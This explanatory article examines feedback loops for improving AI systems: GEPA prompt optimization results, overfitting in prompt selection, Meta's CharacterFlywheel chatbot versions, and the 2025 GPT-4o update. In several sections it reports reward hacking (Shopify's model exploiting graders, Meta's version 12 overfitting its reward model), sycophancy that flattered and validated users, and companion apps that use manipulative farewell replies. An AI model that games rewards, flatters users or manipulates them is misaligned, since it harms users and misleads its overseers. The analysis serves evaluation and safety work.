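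| Test score (%) | Qwen3 8B: start | GRPO | GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini: start | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
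| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, AIME-2025, GRPO led by six points, or fewer than two of the 30 problems. On GPT-4.1 Mini, two other optimizers, TextGrad and Trace, averaged 59.1% and 56.3%, both well below GEPA's average.

The table has one score per cell and no margins of error, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if GEPA ran again. HotpotQA alone accounts for about 40% of the total improvement on GPT-4.1 Mini, and its second-search prompt began as a single line. A company that has spent months on its prompt has probably already made many of the easy improvements.

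### The best of twenty equal prompts

GEPA chooses its final prompt by validation score, so the winner's score will tend to be too high, as with the dozens of summary formats that DoorDash tried. Suppose a team writes 20 prompts that all truly pass 70% of cases, and tests each on the same 50 cases. If the results behave like independent draws, the standard deviation of each measured pass rate is

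√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50) = 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 such draws is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate. The best prompt will therefore appear to pass

0.70 + 1.87 × 0.065 = 0.82

or 82% of cases. The team would announce a 12-point improvement over a prompt that is just as good. In practice, some cases are hard for every prompt, which makes the scores move together and reduces the error. If half the variance comes from this shared difficulty, the best prompt will appear to pass about 79%.

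The team can catch the mistake with a held-out set. If it runs the winner once on 200 new cases, the expected score is 70%, with a margin of error of about six points either way. It should also run the old prompt on the same cases, in case the set is unusually easy or hard.

The held-out set loses this power if the team uses it to choose between prompts. Suppose the team is disappointed with the 70% and keeps trying new prompts, keeping whichever scores best on the held-out set. After 20 attempts with equally good prompts, the best score will average about 76%, again assuming independent draws. This can happen even if nobody reads the held-out cases. The team can slow the damage by using the set only before a release and counting how often it does so, but eventually it needs fresh conversations.

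Agrawal and colleagues measured their results on separate test sets, so this error doesn't inflate the scores in their table. But with Qwen on IFBench, their variant that merges edits from two candidates chose a prompt that scored 28.2% on the test set, compared with 36.9% for the unedited prompt. GEPA returns the candidate with the best validation score, and the unedited prompt was one of the candidates, so the chosen prompt must have scored at least as well as the unedited one on validation.

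### How much of the gain survives

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest later test in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They used GEPA on an agent that runs on GPT-5.4 and writes reports with citations. They gave GEPA 24 training and 24 validation tasks, then tested the result on 500 tasks about topics that appeared in neither set.

The average score on the validation tasks rose from 0.672 to 0.874. On the 500 new tasks, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). The improvement was real, but about three-fifths of the validation gain did not carry over to the new tasks. Scores went up on 287 tasks and down on 147. Across three separate optimization runs, the average gain on held-out tasks was 0.107.

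Nearly half of the winning prompt was answers to training questions. Lumer and colleagues found that these memorised answers didn't explain the gap, since they didn't raise the score even on the questions they answered. They attribute the gap to choosing among prompts on only 24 tasks with a noisy grader. A hand-written prompt based on the general rules GEPA had found produced most of the gain, so a team can use the rules without the answers.

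When the optimizer received one overall score instead of separate comments on each aspect of the citations, its prompts did worse than the starting prompt on new topics. This supports writing several narrow graders, since a model can rewrite the prompt better when the feedback identifies what failed.

Optimization can also make prompts much worse. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% on test questions, compared with 62.4% for the unedited prompt. The optimizer had only 30 training examples, and *MAGE* attributes the drop to overfitting. Each test had just 50 questions, but a 28-point drop is too large to attribute to chance. The main experiments used GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model.

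Automatic rewriting helps less when the starting prompt is already good. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) applied GEPA to a well-structured prompt for screening material for evidence reviews. Over five repeated splits of the data, the best-balanced setting raised F1 by about 0.008, from a baseline of 0.840. In *RLPE* (2026), most models gained no more than three points on any benchmark when they revised their own prompts after reading fresh traces. The exception was a small untrained model whose first prompts were poor.

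Results on reasoning models are mixed. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found no statistically significant accuracy gain from structured prompt search on the strongest ones, and all six optimization methods tied on a set of 190 hard problems. But *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a maths benchmark by 5.6 points. That gain is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0047), though it comes from a single optimization run. A hand-written prompt raised the score by 2 points, which could easily be chance. GEPA's prompt told the model to output only the final boxed answer, which also cut the average response time from 66 to 46 seconds.

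These findings may be consistent. An instruction about the form of an answer can help a model that already knows how to solve the problem, but rewording the prompt won't supply knowledge the model lacks. *Compile as Hypothesis* recommends retrieval or a stronger model in that case.

ESPO (2026), a rival optimizer, beat GEPA by an average of 3.76 points on seven benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, over three runs. Its developers ran the comparison, so independent tests would be useful. ESPO diagnoses all the errors together, whereas GEPA looks at a few at a time. Adding only this step to GEPA raised its average from 70.9% to 73.2% in a single run. This gives some support to counting failures across many traces before changing anything, because a few traces may not include the most common problem.

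*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) gives the whole job to agents that keep notes on what they have tried. In one case, an agent chose a prompt it had never scored on the validation set. That prompt got 52.0% on the test, while the prompt with the best validation score got 49.3%. The paper suggests that the agent's accumulated understanding was a better guide than the validation scores, but the test had 150 questions, so the difference is only four answers.

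It is also unclear how well an optimized prompt works on another model. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimized for Qwen raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by nine points. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that prompts optimized for DeepSeek-V3.2 did not reliably transfer to other models, and a hand-written prompt beat GEPA's on both benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. That paper's percentages are consistent with only 36 questions per benchmark, so some of these differences may be one or two answers. A team that changes its model should test the old prompt and a simpler one on the new model.

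### Generic improvements can make things worse

Many people try to improve prompts without an optimizer, by adding general advice about being accurate, clear and complete. Commey (2026) tested the effect of such additions in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*. The first version, from January 2026, was titled *When "Better" Prompts Hurt* and used one small model, Llama 3 8B. With the "improved" prompt, the number of tests the model passed fell from 20 to 18 out of 20 for extracting structured data and from 14 to 12 out of 15 for answering from supplied documents with citations. It rose from 8 to 10 out of 15 for following instructions.

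Each result therefore changed by only two cases, too few to show much. The old table is also inconsistent, since it gives the original prompt a 100% score on individual document checks but shows it failing one of the 15 cases. Commey has since redone the experiment with 30 cases per task, five versions of the prompt, and a second small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed with three of the prompt versions.

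| Model and task | Basic prompt | Generic rules added | Full "improved" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Llama 3, answers with citations | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5, answers with citations | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |

The extraction result has reversed. With the basic prompt, Llama 3 passed every extraction case in the first version and none in the second, probably because the new test fails any reply with text around the data and the basic prompt didn't forbid such text clearly enough. A stricter grader can change whether a prompt edit looks helpful or harmful.

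Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 on answers with citations is far too large to be chance, and the same rules slightly raised Llama's score. But the test checks for citation marks and expected words, so some of the failed answers may have been correct. Commey also wrote all the prompts and tests, and today's leading models may be less sensitive to prompt changes. The study is still a good reason to rerun every test after a prompt change, because a team that checked only extraction would have released the full prompt to Qwen's users and missed the damage to citations.

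### What OpenAI's recipes demonstrate

*Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), a recipe from OpenAI and the consultancy Bain, describes a loop built around a model that summarises sections of a drug application. Four graders check each summary for exact chemical names, a length of about 100 words, similarity to the source text and overall quality. If too few graders pass the summary, another model rewrites the prompt and the loop runs again, up to three times per section.

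The published log doesn't support the recipe's conclusion that the prompt improved. The starting prompt failed on the first section with a score of 0.805, while its second replacement passed with 0.762 because the rules accept any summary that satisfies three of the four graders. The final prompt averaged 0.802 over three later sections, but the loop never ran the starting prompt on those sections for comparison. The loop also picks the winner by adding up scores, which favors prompts that were tested on more sections.

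The final prompt tells a summarisation assistant to reproduce every detail and not to paraphrase or summarise, even though one of the graders rewards outputs of about 100 words. A person reading the prompt would probably notice the contradiction.

Kwatra and colleagues then ran GEPA on the same task, and the validation score rose from 0.218 to 0.235. They write that GEPA trained on one dataset and validated on another, but in their code the validation sections are also part of the training set. They don't explain why scores from the same graders are so much lower than in the first loop. The recipe usefully shows how to connect graders to a prompt writer and keep old versions for a rollback, but it only illustrates the improvement.

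OpenAI's recipe *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (May 2026) gives more of the work to Codex, the company's coding agent. Its example is an agent that answers questions about a fictional company for a possible buyer. The company's files contain deliberate traps, such as a board presentation that reports $43.0 million in annual recurring revenue when the finance department's figure is $36.9 million. The agent answers five questions, and a model turns the traces and feedback into five tests. Another tool, HALO, then analyzes all of this material and recommends changes for Codex to make.

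All five tests passed before anyone changed the agent. The "human" feedback was written into the recipe's code in advance. In the recipe, Codex doesn't make the changes and nobody reruns the agent, so there is no before-and-after result. HALO's top recommendation was to store the correct facts about revenue, cash and customers where the agent could use them. Those facts would help only with this company, much like the answers in Lumer and colleagues' winning prompt, while rules about which source to trust might also help with the next one.

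In a second recipe that month, OpenAI's *Build iterative repair loops with Codex* (2026), Codex does edit files. It updates three outdated programming tutorials, runs each one and uses any errors to guide the next attempt. Running the code tests the edits without relying on a model's opinion. But the sample files specify in advance whether a tutorial needs one, two or three passes, and the loop won't accept it any sooner. The recipe therefore can't show how many attempts a repair takes, or that later attempts are better.

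### A coding agent in a working tax product

*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) reports results from Tax AI, a system that accountants at firms in the Crete network used to prepare 7,000 tax returns. The system drafts each return from the client's documents, and the accountants correct the draft before filing. The system then records each difference between its draft and the filed return.

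If, for example, accountants keep filling in the number of days a property was rented because Tax AI leaves it out, the team groups these corrections into a test set. Codex receives the tests, traces, source documents and code. It looks for the cause, makes a change, runs the new tests and broader regression tests, and submits the change to an engineer for review. If the evidence is ambiguous, the case goes back to the product team.

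The share of returns with at least 75% of their fields correct rose from a quarter at launch to 86% within six weeks. The returns also became more complex during the season, which makes the improvement more impressive if the same was true of the scored returns. But there was no comparison group, and engineers and accountants worked on the product throughout, so the figures don't show how much Codex contributed. Rental properties alone took about six weeks and substantial engineering work to reach 90% precision and recall. Fields were also scored against the filed return, so an error that the accountant missed counts as correct.

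### Choosing what to change

Codex could change several parts of Tax AI. A field might be missing because the software didn't support it, because the system read the wrong document, or because of a fault in the code that copies values into the tax software. The grader might also have counted an accountant's personal preference as an error. An optimizer that can edit only the prompt will try to fix all of these by rewording it.

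A prompt edit is the right first step when the model had the information and ability to do the task but lacked a clear instruction. If the leasing assistant's prompt has no instruction to check the calendar before offering a tour, adding one takes a minute and is easy to undo.

If the prompt already contains the line and the assistant sometimes ignores it, repeating it is a weak fix. A better one is to make the booking tool reject any time that isn't free, since code applies the rule every time. If the calendar lists Sunday as open, the team has to correct the calendar. If a policy document is missing, the team has to change the documents or the search, and it can confirm that this is the problem by rerunning the question with the right document pasted in.

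Fine-tuning makes most sense for a narrow, stable task with hundreds or thousands of reliable examples, especially when a smaller model would save money. NVIDIA's router fits this description. Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model next month's rental prices, which belong in a document that staff can update. In the GEPA experiment, prompt editing generally beat reinforcement learning with far fewer rollouts, so it is usually worth trying first. Training also has risks, and Shopify's model learned to exploit the graders.

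### When the rules pile up

One objection is that prompts grow with every fix until their rules conflict. Shopify calls this "Death by a Thousand Instructions". As Sidekick gained tools, its prompt filled with special cases and conflicting guidance that slowed the system and made it very hard to maintain.

Optimizers can also make prompts longer without improving them. In Lumer and colleagues' main run, the agent's two prompts grew from 1,069 words to 3,611, and the candidates that grew even longer did worse. *ESPO* reports that GEPA kept adding minor rules to a prompt that was already good while accuracy stalled. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA's prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, but MIPROv2's prompts contain worked examples, so the comparison is weak evidence that all of GEPA's rules are necessary.

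Even irrelevant text in a prompt can make a model less accurate. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at maths. The resulting prompt included trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer. Ordinary clutter will rarely be this harmful, since GEPA was searching for the worst case, but nobody would have guessed the effect from reading the prompt.

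Shopify supplies instructions only when they are relevant. When Sidekick calls a tool, the tool returns its data along with instructions for using that data, and the main prompt keeps only the basic rules. A leasing assistant could similarly receive the instruction to cancel the old appointment along with the details of the existing booking. Shopify can also vary the instructions by model version or by the page a merchant is viewing. It reports that performance improved on every metric but gives no figures.

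This reduces the number of rules active at any moment, but the system now has to recognise when each rule applies. If the assistant never looks up the existing booking, it never receives the instruction to cancel that booking. Two rules can still conflict when a request needs both. The team's tests should therefore include requests that combine several tasks, such as a message from a renter who wants to move a tour and report a broken heater.

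Teams can also remove rules. If a line was added to correct a fault in an older model, the team can run the full test set several times with and without it to see whether it is still needed. A small test set may miss a rare failure that the line prevents, so rules about serious harm deserve more caution than rules about formatting.

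## Meta's social chatbots over fifteen model versions

Tax AI's drafts improved during the tax season, but without a comparison group nobody could tell how much of that came from the improvement loop. Meta had a comparison group for every chatbot version it released after launch. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta made 15 versions by further training its own 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by April 2025.

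Because users' conversations become training examples, this is mainly a data flywheel. Meta keeps the conversations it uses for offline tests separate.

### One turn of the loop

Each cycle starts with conversations between users and the current version. Meta filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and adjusts the mix. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% of the sample must be first turns.

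Annotators read a character's description and a conversation, then choose the more engaging of two replies. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. In separate sessions, they mildly provoke a character to see whether it follows its description. Meta filters out pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, because a model could otherwise learn to judge replies by these features alone.

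The annotators' choices train a reward model, which gives each reply a score that predicts their preferences. If replies A and B have scores a and b,

probability that an annotator prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

Meta then generates several replies to recent messages and trains the chat model to imitate the highest-scoring ones. Next, it trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO, the method Shopify used, in later versions.

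The candidate model then goes through offline tests, including standard benchmarks, automatic checks for faults such as needless refusals, and a win rate, which is how often the reward model rates the new version's reply above the old version's. The last step is a seven-day A/B test, which typically sends 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one.

### Eight live tests

Meta judges the live tests by two measures. Engagement breadth is the share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged with the chatbot, averaged over all users in the group. Engagement depth is the average total engagement among users who engaged at all. The paper's appendix gives daily participation and messages sent as examples.

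Suppose a group has ten users. Five never chat, and the other five each chat on two of the seven days and send 20 messages. Breadth is 14.3% and depth is 20 messages. The lifts Meta reports are relative, so an 8.8% lift would raise breadth from 14.3% to about 15.5%.

Depth can rise because people leave. If 50 users send 20 messages each and another 50 send 2 each, depth is 11. If ten of the light users then leave, depth rises to 12, although nobody is sending more messages. Breadth would fall, however, so a team needs both measures.

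| Version | Breadth lift (%) | Depth lift (%) | Win rate, user traffic (%) | Win rate, internal traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | 3.5 ± 4.4 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| 9 | 1.7 ± 1.0 | 1.4 ± 4.5 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 3.8 ± 3.5 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| 11 | 4.5 ± 1.0 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| 12 | 0.05 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| 13 | 2.1 ± 0.6 | 19.4 ± 2.3 | 58.8 | 57.3 |
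| 14 | 8.8 ± 2.4 | 11.2 ± 3.9 | 68.1 | 57.3 |
| 15 | 0.4 ± 0.5 | 5.0 ± 1.0 | 55.7 | 50.3 |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions beat the one before on both measures. Their figures show that seven versions improved in breadth and seven in depth, but not the same seven, so only six improved on both. That is still a strong record, and for four of the six (10, 11, 13 and 14) both gains exceeded the margin of error. Version 11's gain in depth was about seven times its margin of error, so it was almost certainly not luck.

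Some of the gains came from new features. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, which accounts for its whole gain in breadth. In version 10, characters began sending pictures unprompted, and Nie and colleagues call this the main cause of the increase. An A/B test measures the combined effect of every change, so these two results are weak evidence of how well the loop corrects bad replies.

### Adding up the gains

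Multiplying the eight lifts gives a total increase of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. Meta doesn't publish these totals, and they are unsafe to rely on.

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, show how large the error can be. They ran eight rounds of automatic prompt rewriting on Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and tested up to three new prompts per round on users for about 48 hours. They measured the share of users who returned the next day. Multiplying the winners' measured gains gave a total of 29.4%, but each prompt won partly by luck.

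Their correction pulls each measured gain toward the average for all 19 candidates:

corrected gain = average + b × (measured gain − average), where b = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the estimated spread of the candidates' true effects, and s is the standard error of the measured gain. b gets smaller as the test gets noisier. In the last round, the winner gained 6.53% with a standard error of 3.07. With an average of 1.02% and a τ of 1.88, b is 0.27 and the corrected gain is 2.5%. The corrected total for all eight rounds was 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

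Meta's biggest gains would shrink much less, because the errors on them are small. But Meta also tested promising training methods on live users, and it doesn't say how many candidates it rejected. The comparison group for version 13 is unclear. If that group used version 12, part of the 19.4% gain in depth only made up for version 12's loss, and the improvement over version 11 was about 16% (0.971 × 1.194 = 1.159).

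The direct way to measure the total improvement is to keep a small group of users on an old version for several months. Meta reports no such group. Zhu and colleagues had none either, because their company's policy forbids keeping users on a prompt it strongly believes is worse. Meta also didn't compare its loop with another way of improving the chatbot, such as occasional retraining on bought data. Its A/B tests show that most new versions beat the one in use over a week, but not that the loop was the best use of the effort.

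Meta's chart shows overall engagement rising steeply, though Nie and colleagues warn that model updates weren't the only cause. Such a rise is hard to interpret without random assignment. For example, *Sports Agent* (2026) reports that the share of users who came back after seven days was 2.39 times as high in October 2026, with an improved system, as in July with the old one. But the sports calendar also changes between July and October, and the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the new system.

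### Following the character's instructions

The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. A model graded the replies, which came from chats where staff and experts gently challenged the characters. Nie and colleagues don't report how often the grader agreed with people. On a broader test set, violations fell from about 27% to 16%.

Version 7 had already reached 7.5% before the public launch, so data from public users can't explain most of the fall. A more likely cause is that annotators had been marking these violations and rewriting the replies.

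Meta also reports that scores on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, rose from 59.2% to 84.8%. But Llama 3.1 scored 87.5% before Meta turned it into a social chatbot. The early training had damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, and later versions mostly restored it.

Other abilities didn't fully recover. By version 14, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, had fallen from the original model's 68.0% to 58.7%, and the score on MBPP, a programming test, had fallen from 86.0% to 55.8%. Few people will ask a fictional character to write code, but a company using the same loop for a general assistant would have to take these losses seriously.

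The best evidence of better reliability comes from fixes for specific failures. Characters often answered Hindi speakers in English, partly because the reward model favored English replies. Meta collected examples of the failure and extra preference pairs to correct the reward model. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. A separate measure put the language match for Hindi at 86% in version 15, so the problem hadn't disappeared. Meta also cut endlessly repeating replies in live traffic by 57.8%.

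### Version 12

In offline tests, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of cases on user traffic, but in only 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from staff and contractors. In the A/B test, breadth was flat and depth fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting to the reward model. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it overrates some replies. Reinforcement learning searches for the highest-scoring replies, so it will eventually find those overrated ones.

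An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this happens. A chatbot can give a good, mediocre or bad reply, with true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a string of emojis, that only the bad reply has. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(reward ÷ λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller λ means stronger training.

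| | Good reply | Mediocre reply | Bad reply | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Mild training (λ = 0.1) | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Strong training (λ = 0.02) | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Before training, the reward model looks useful because it ranks the good reply above the mediocre one and the bad reply is rare. Mild training improves the chatbot, but strong training ruins it even as the average reward keeps rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces this pattern to earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which the gap between learned and true reward grew predictably with the strength of training.

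Meta's earlier versions had shown milder signs of this. Before the public release, annotators compared six versions with their predecessors, and the reward model gave all six a higher win rate (53.6% to 57.6%) than the annotators did (50.2% to 52.5%). Meta didn't run these comparisons after the release, so version 12 didn't get one.

After version 12, Meta decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%. It also treats a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. Nie and colleagues write that later versions kept to these limits, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic and the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done very well. Meta can't know where the limit should be because it has had only one clear failure.

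The gap between the two win rates looks like the better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. This conclusion also rests on one failure, but it makes sense because real improvements should usually carry over to conversations from a different source. A second reward model wouldn't have been enough to catch the failure. Meta had one that compared two replies directly, and it picked version 12 on user traffic 66.8% of the time. Both models learned from the same annotators' preferences, so they probably shared some mistakes.

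Correcting the reward model doesn't remove every unwanted pattern from the chat model's replies. When Meta hid emojis from the reward model, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chat model copied the style of earlier messages.

### How quickly feedback goes out of date

Meta retrained its reward model as new batches of annotations arrived. A model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 predicted annotators' choices correctly 72.5% of the time on that month's batch of stored conversations. Its accuracy fell to 57.2% on the October batch, compared with 50% for guessing. On conversations that annotators had held themselves, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%. Across all the later batches, the reward models scored about 56% to 62% on stored conversations and 50% to 55% on the annotators' own.

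Adding the new batch to the training data restored most of the accuracy without making the reward model worse on old batches. The September model scored 57%, 56% and 58% on the next three batches. Nearly all of the drop came at the first step, which suggests that the model didn't gradually become outdated. Each batch may instead have had its own peculiarities, such as new features or a different way of generating replies. Either way, a reward model that did well on last month's data may not score next month's chatbot accurately.

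Training changes the chatbot's replies, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable in a reward model fitted to the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that such a model can be wrong about the new replies even with unlimited data on the old ones.

Meta also tested the value of fresh data on live users. It trained two models from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on the latest conversations achieved 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Nie and colleagues give no margins of error for this comparison, but it is the paper's most direct evidence for the need to keep collecting new conversations as the model changes.

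A laboratory study found limits to this benefit. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the cycle of collecting preferences, training a reward model and training a chatbot four times. Combining preferences from every round worked much better than using only the latest. With most methods, gains shrank after three rounds, and some overfitting remained after four. The study used very small models and a larger model in place of human annotators, so the number of rounds may not apply to Meta.

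### One annotator or three

Meta had three people judge each pair of replies in a sample, then trained reward models on their judgments. On a test set with one randomly chosen label per pair, accuracy barely changed, from 59.0% before training to between 58.9% and 60.2% afterwards. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.8% to about 71%.

Noisy labels shrink real improvements. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a will appear to have an accuracy of

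a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e = e + a × (1 − 2e)

With 30% wrong labels, an improvement of four points looks like 1.6 points, which a modest test set can easily miss.

Unanimous pairs are also easier, and they leave out the questions on which users' tastes differ. A reward model could improve on them without improving on the rest, so a team should report both scores.

Models trained on single labels did about as well on the unanimous test as models trained only on unanimous pairs, probably because random errors partly cancel out over many examples. A team with a limited budget can therefore save triple labelling for its test set.

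### Engagement as a target

Meta justifies its measures by pointing out that social conversation has no right answers. A fictional friend can't be tested against known solutions the way a maths assistant can, but the team can at least measure how users behave in a controlled experiment. Training can't optimize this behavior directly, so Meta uses a reward model as a substitute.

Meta relies mainly on trained annotators because users' live reactions can be misleading. Users often don't give a thumbs-up after a useful clarifying question. They tend to give one at the end of a chat, when the character thanks them or says goodnight. A model trained on these ratings therefore learns to be wordy and flattering. After version 12, Meta used predictions of users' reactions only to help choose training examples.

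For an entertainment product, people coming back is reasonable evidence that they enjoy it. But engagement doesn't measure reliability, since a user may send more messages because the character misunderstood the first one. Several studies also suggest that higher engagement doesn't always mean greater welfare.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. In their audit of popular apps, which didn't include Meta's, 37% of farewells received a manipulative reply, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint of something interesting to come. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase was driven by anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment. A chatbot that learned to reply this way could score higher on engagement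 depth.

A seven-day test may also be too short. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a four-week randomized trial with 2,028 British adults, using the same Llama model that Meta started from. Some participants talked to a version adjusted to seek a relationship, which shared feelings and showed interest in the user, while others talked to a more distant version. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking version 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session its lead had shrunk to four points. At the average rate of change, the lead would have fallen by only about a point and a half over the first five weekday sessions, so a one-week test would have measured it near its peak.

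Participants' sadness at the end of conversations grew, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking version. That version had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The lack of a detectable effect is more evidence against a wellbeing benefit than evidence of harm, at least for the general population over a month.

Serious harm seems to be concentrated among fewer people, so averages can hide it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Messages expressing romantic interest tended to come before much longer conversations. This is only a correlation, and the participants were chosen because they had reported harm, but an engagement measure would rate those conversations among the chatbot's best.

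Meta requires each new version to pass automatic safety checks and a review by people who try to make it misbehave, and its filters block unsafe messages during chats. But Nie and colleagues report no live measure of wellbeing, regret or loneliness, so their results can't show whether users were better off.

Zhu and colleagues also optimized for users coming back, and they are more open about the compromise. They would prefer to measure changes in symptoms, but these take too long to appear and require surveys that many users won't complete. They cite research in which heavier use of Ash was associated with greater improvement in depression scores, although people who feel better may be more willing to keep using it.

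Under Zhu and colleagues' promotion rule, a poor result on another measure can rule out a candidate. In the fourth round, they excluded a prompt that made Ash's replies shorter. Its effect on next-day returns was acceptable, but a grader found sycophancy in 13.8% of its messages, compared with 2.7% for the current prompt.

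## Two releases that passed their tests, ChatGPT in April 2025 and Claude Code in spring 2026

Zhu and colleagues could reject a sycophantic prompt for Ash because they had a grader for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. OpenAI had no such test in its release process in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problems that followed. In spring 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code worse with three changes that had all passed its own tests. Both companies published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

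### The ChatGPT update

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the old version, which took about 24 hours.

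OpenAI had checked the update in four ways. It ran offline tests of abilities such as maths, coding and chat. Experts talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran safety tests, which focused mainly on harm by malicious users, and finally a small A/B test.

The offline results were generally good, and people in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the experts felt its behavior was slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behavior discourage it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the experts' vague unease and released the model.

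The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked. The update included a new reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the A/B test also counted. Training pushed the model toward replies that earned approval, so if it worked at all, a good test result was likely whether or not the replies were good for people. A larger A/B test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The test also covered side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but flattery can improve both.

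Besides adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial separately but may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI gives no results for a version trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed.

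### How approval rewards agreement

A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so it helps find failures. Approval is less reliable when the user is mistaken. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined comparisons that Anthropic had collected from people for training. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. A model trained on these preferences also rewarded truthfulness.

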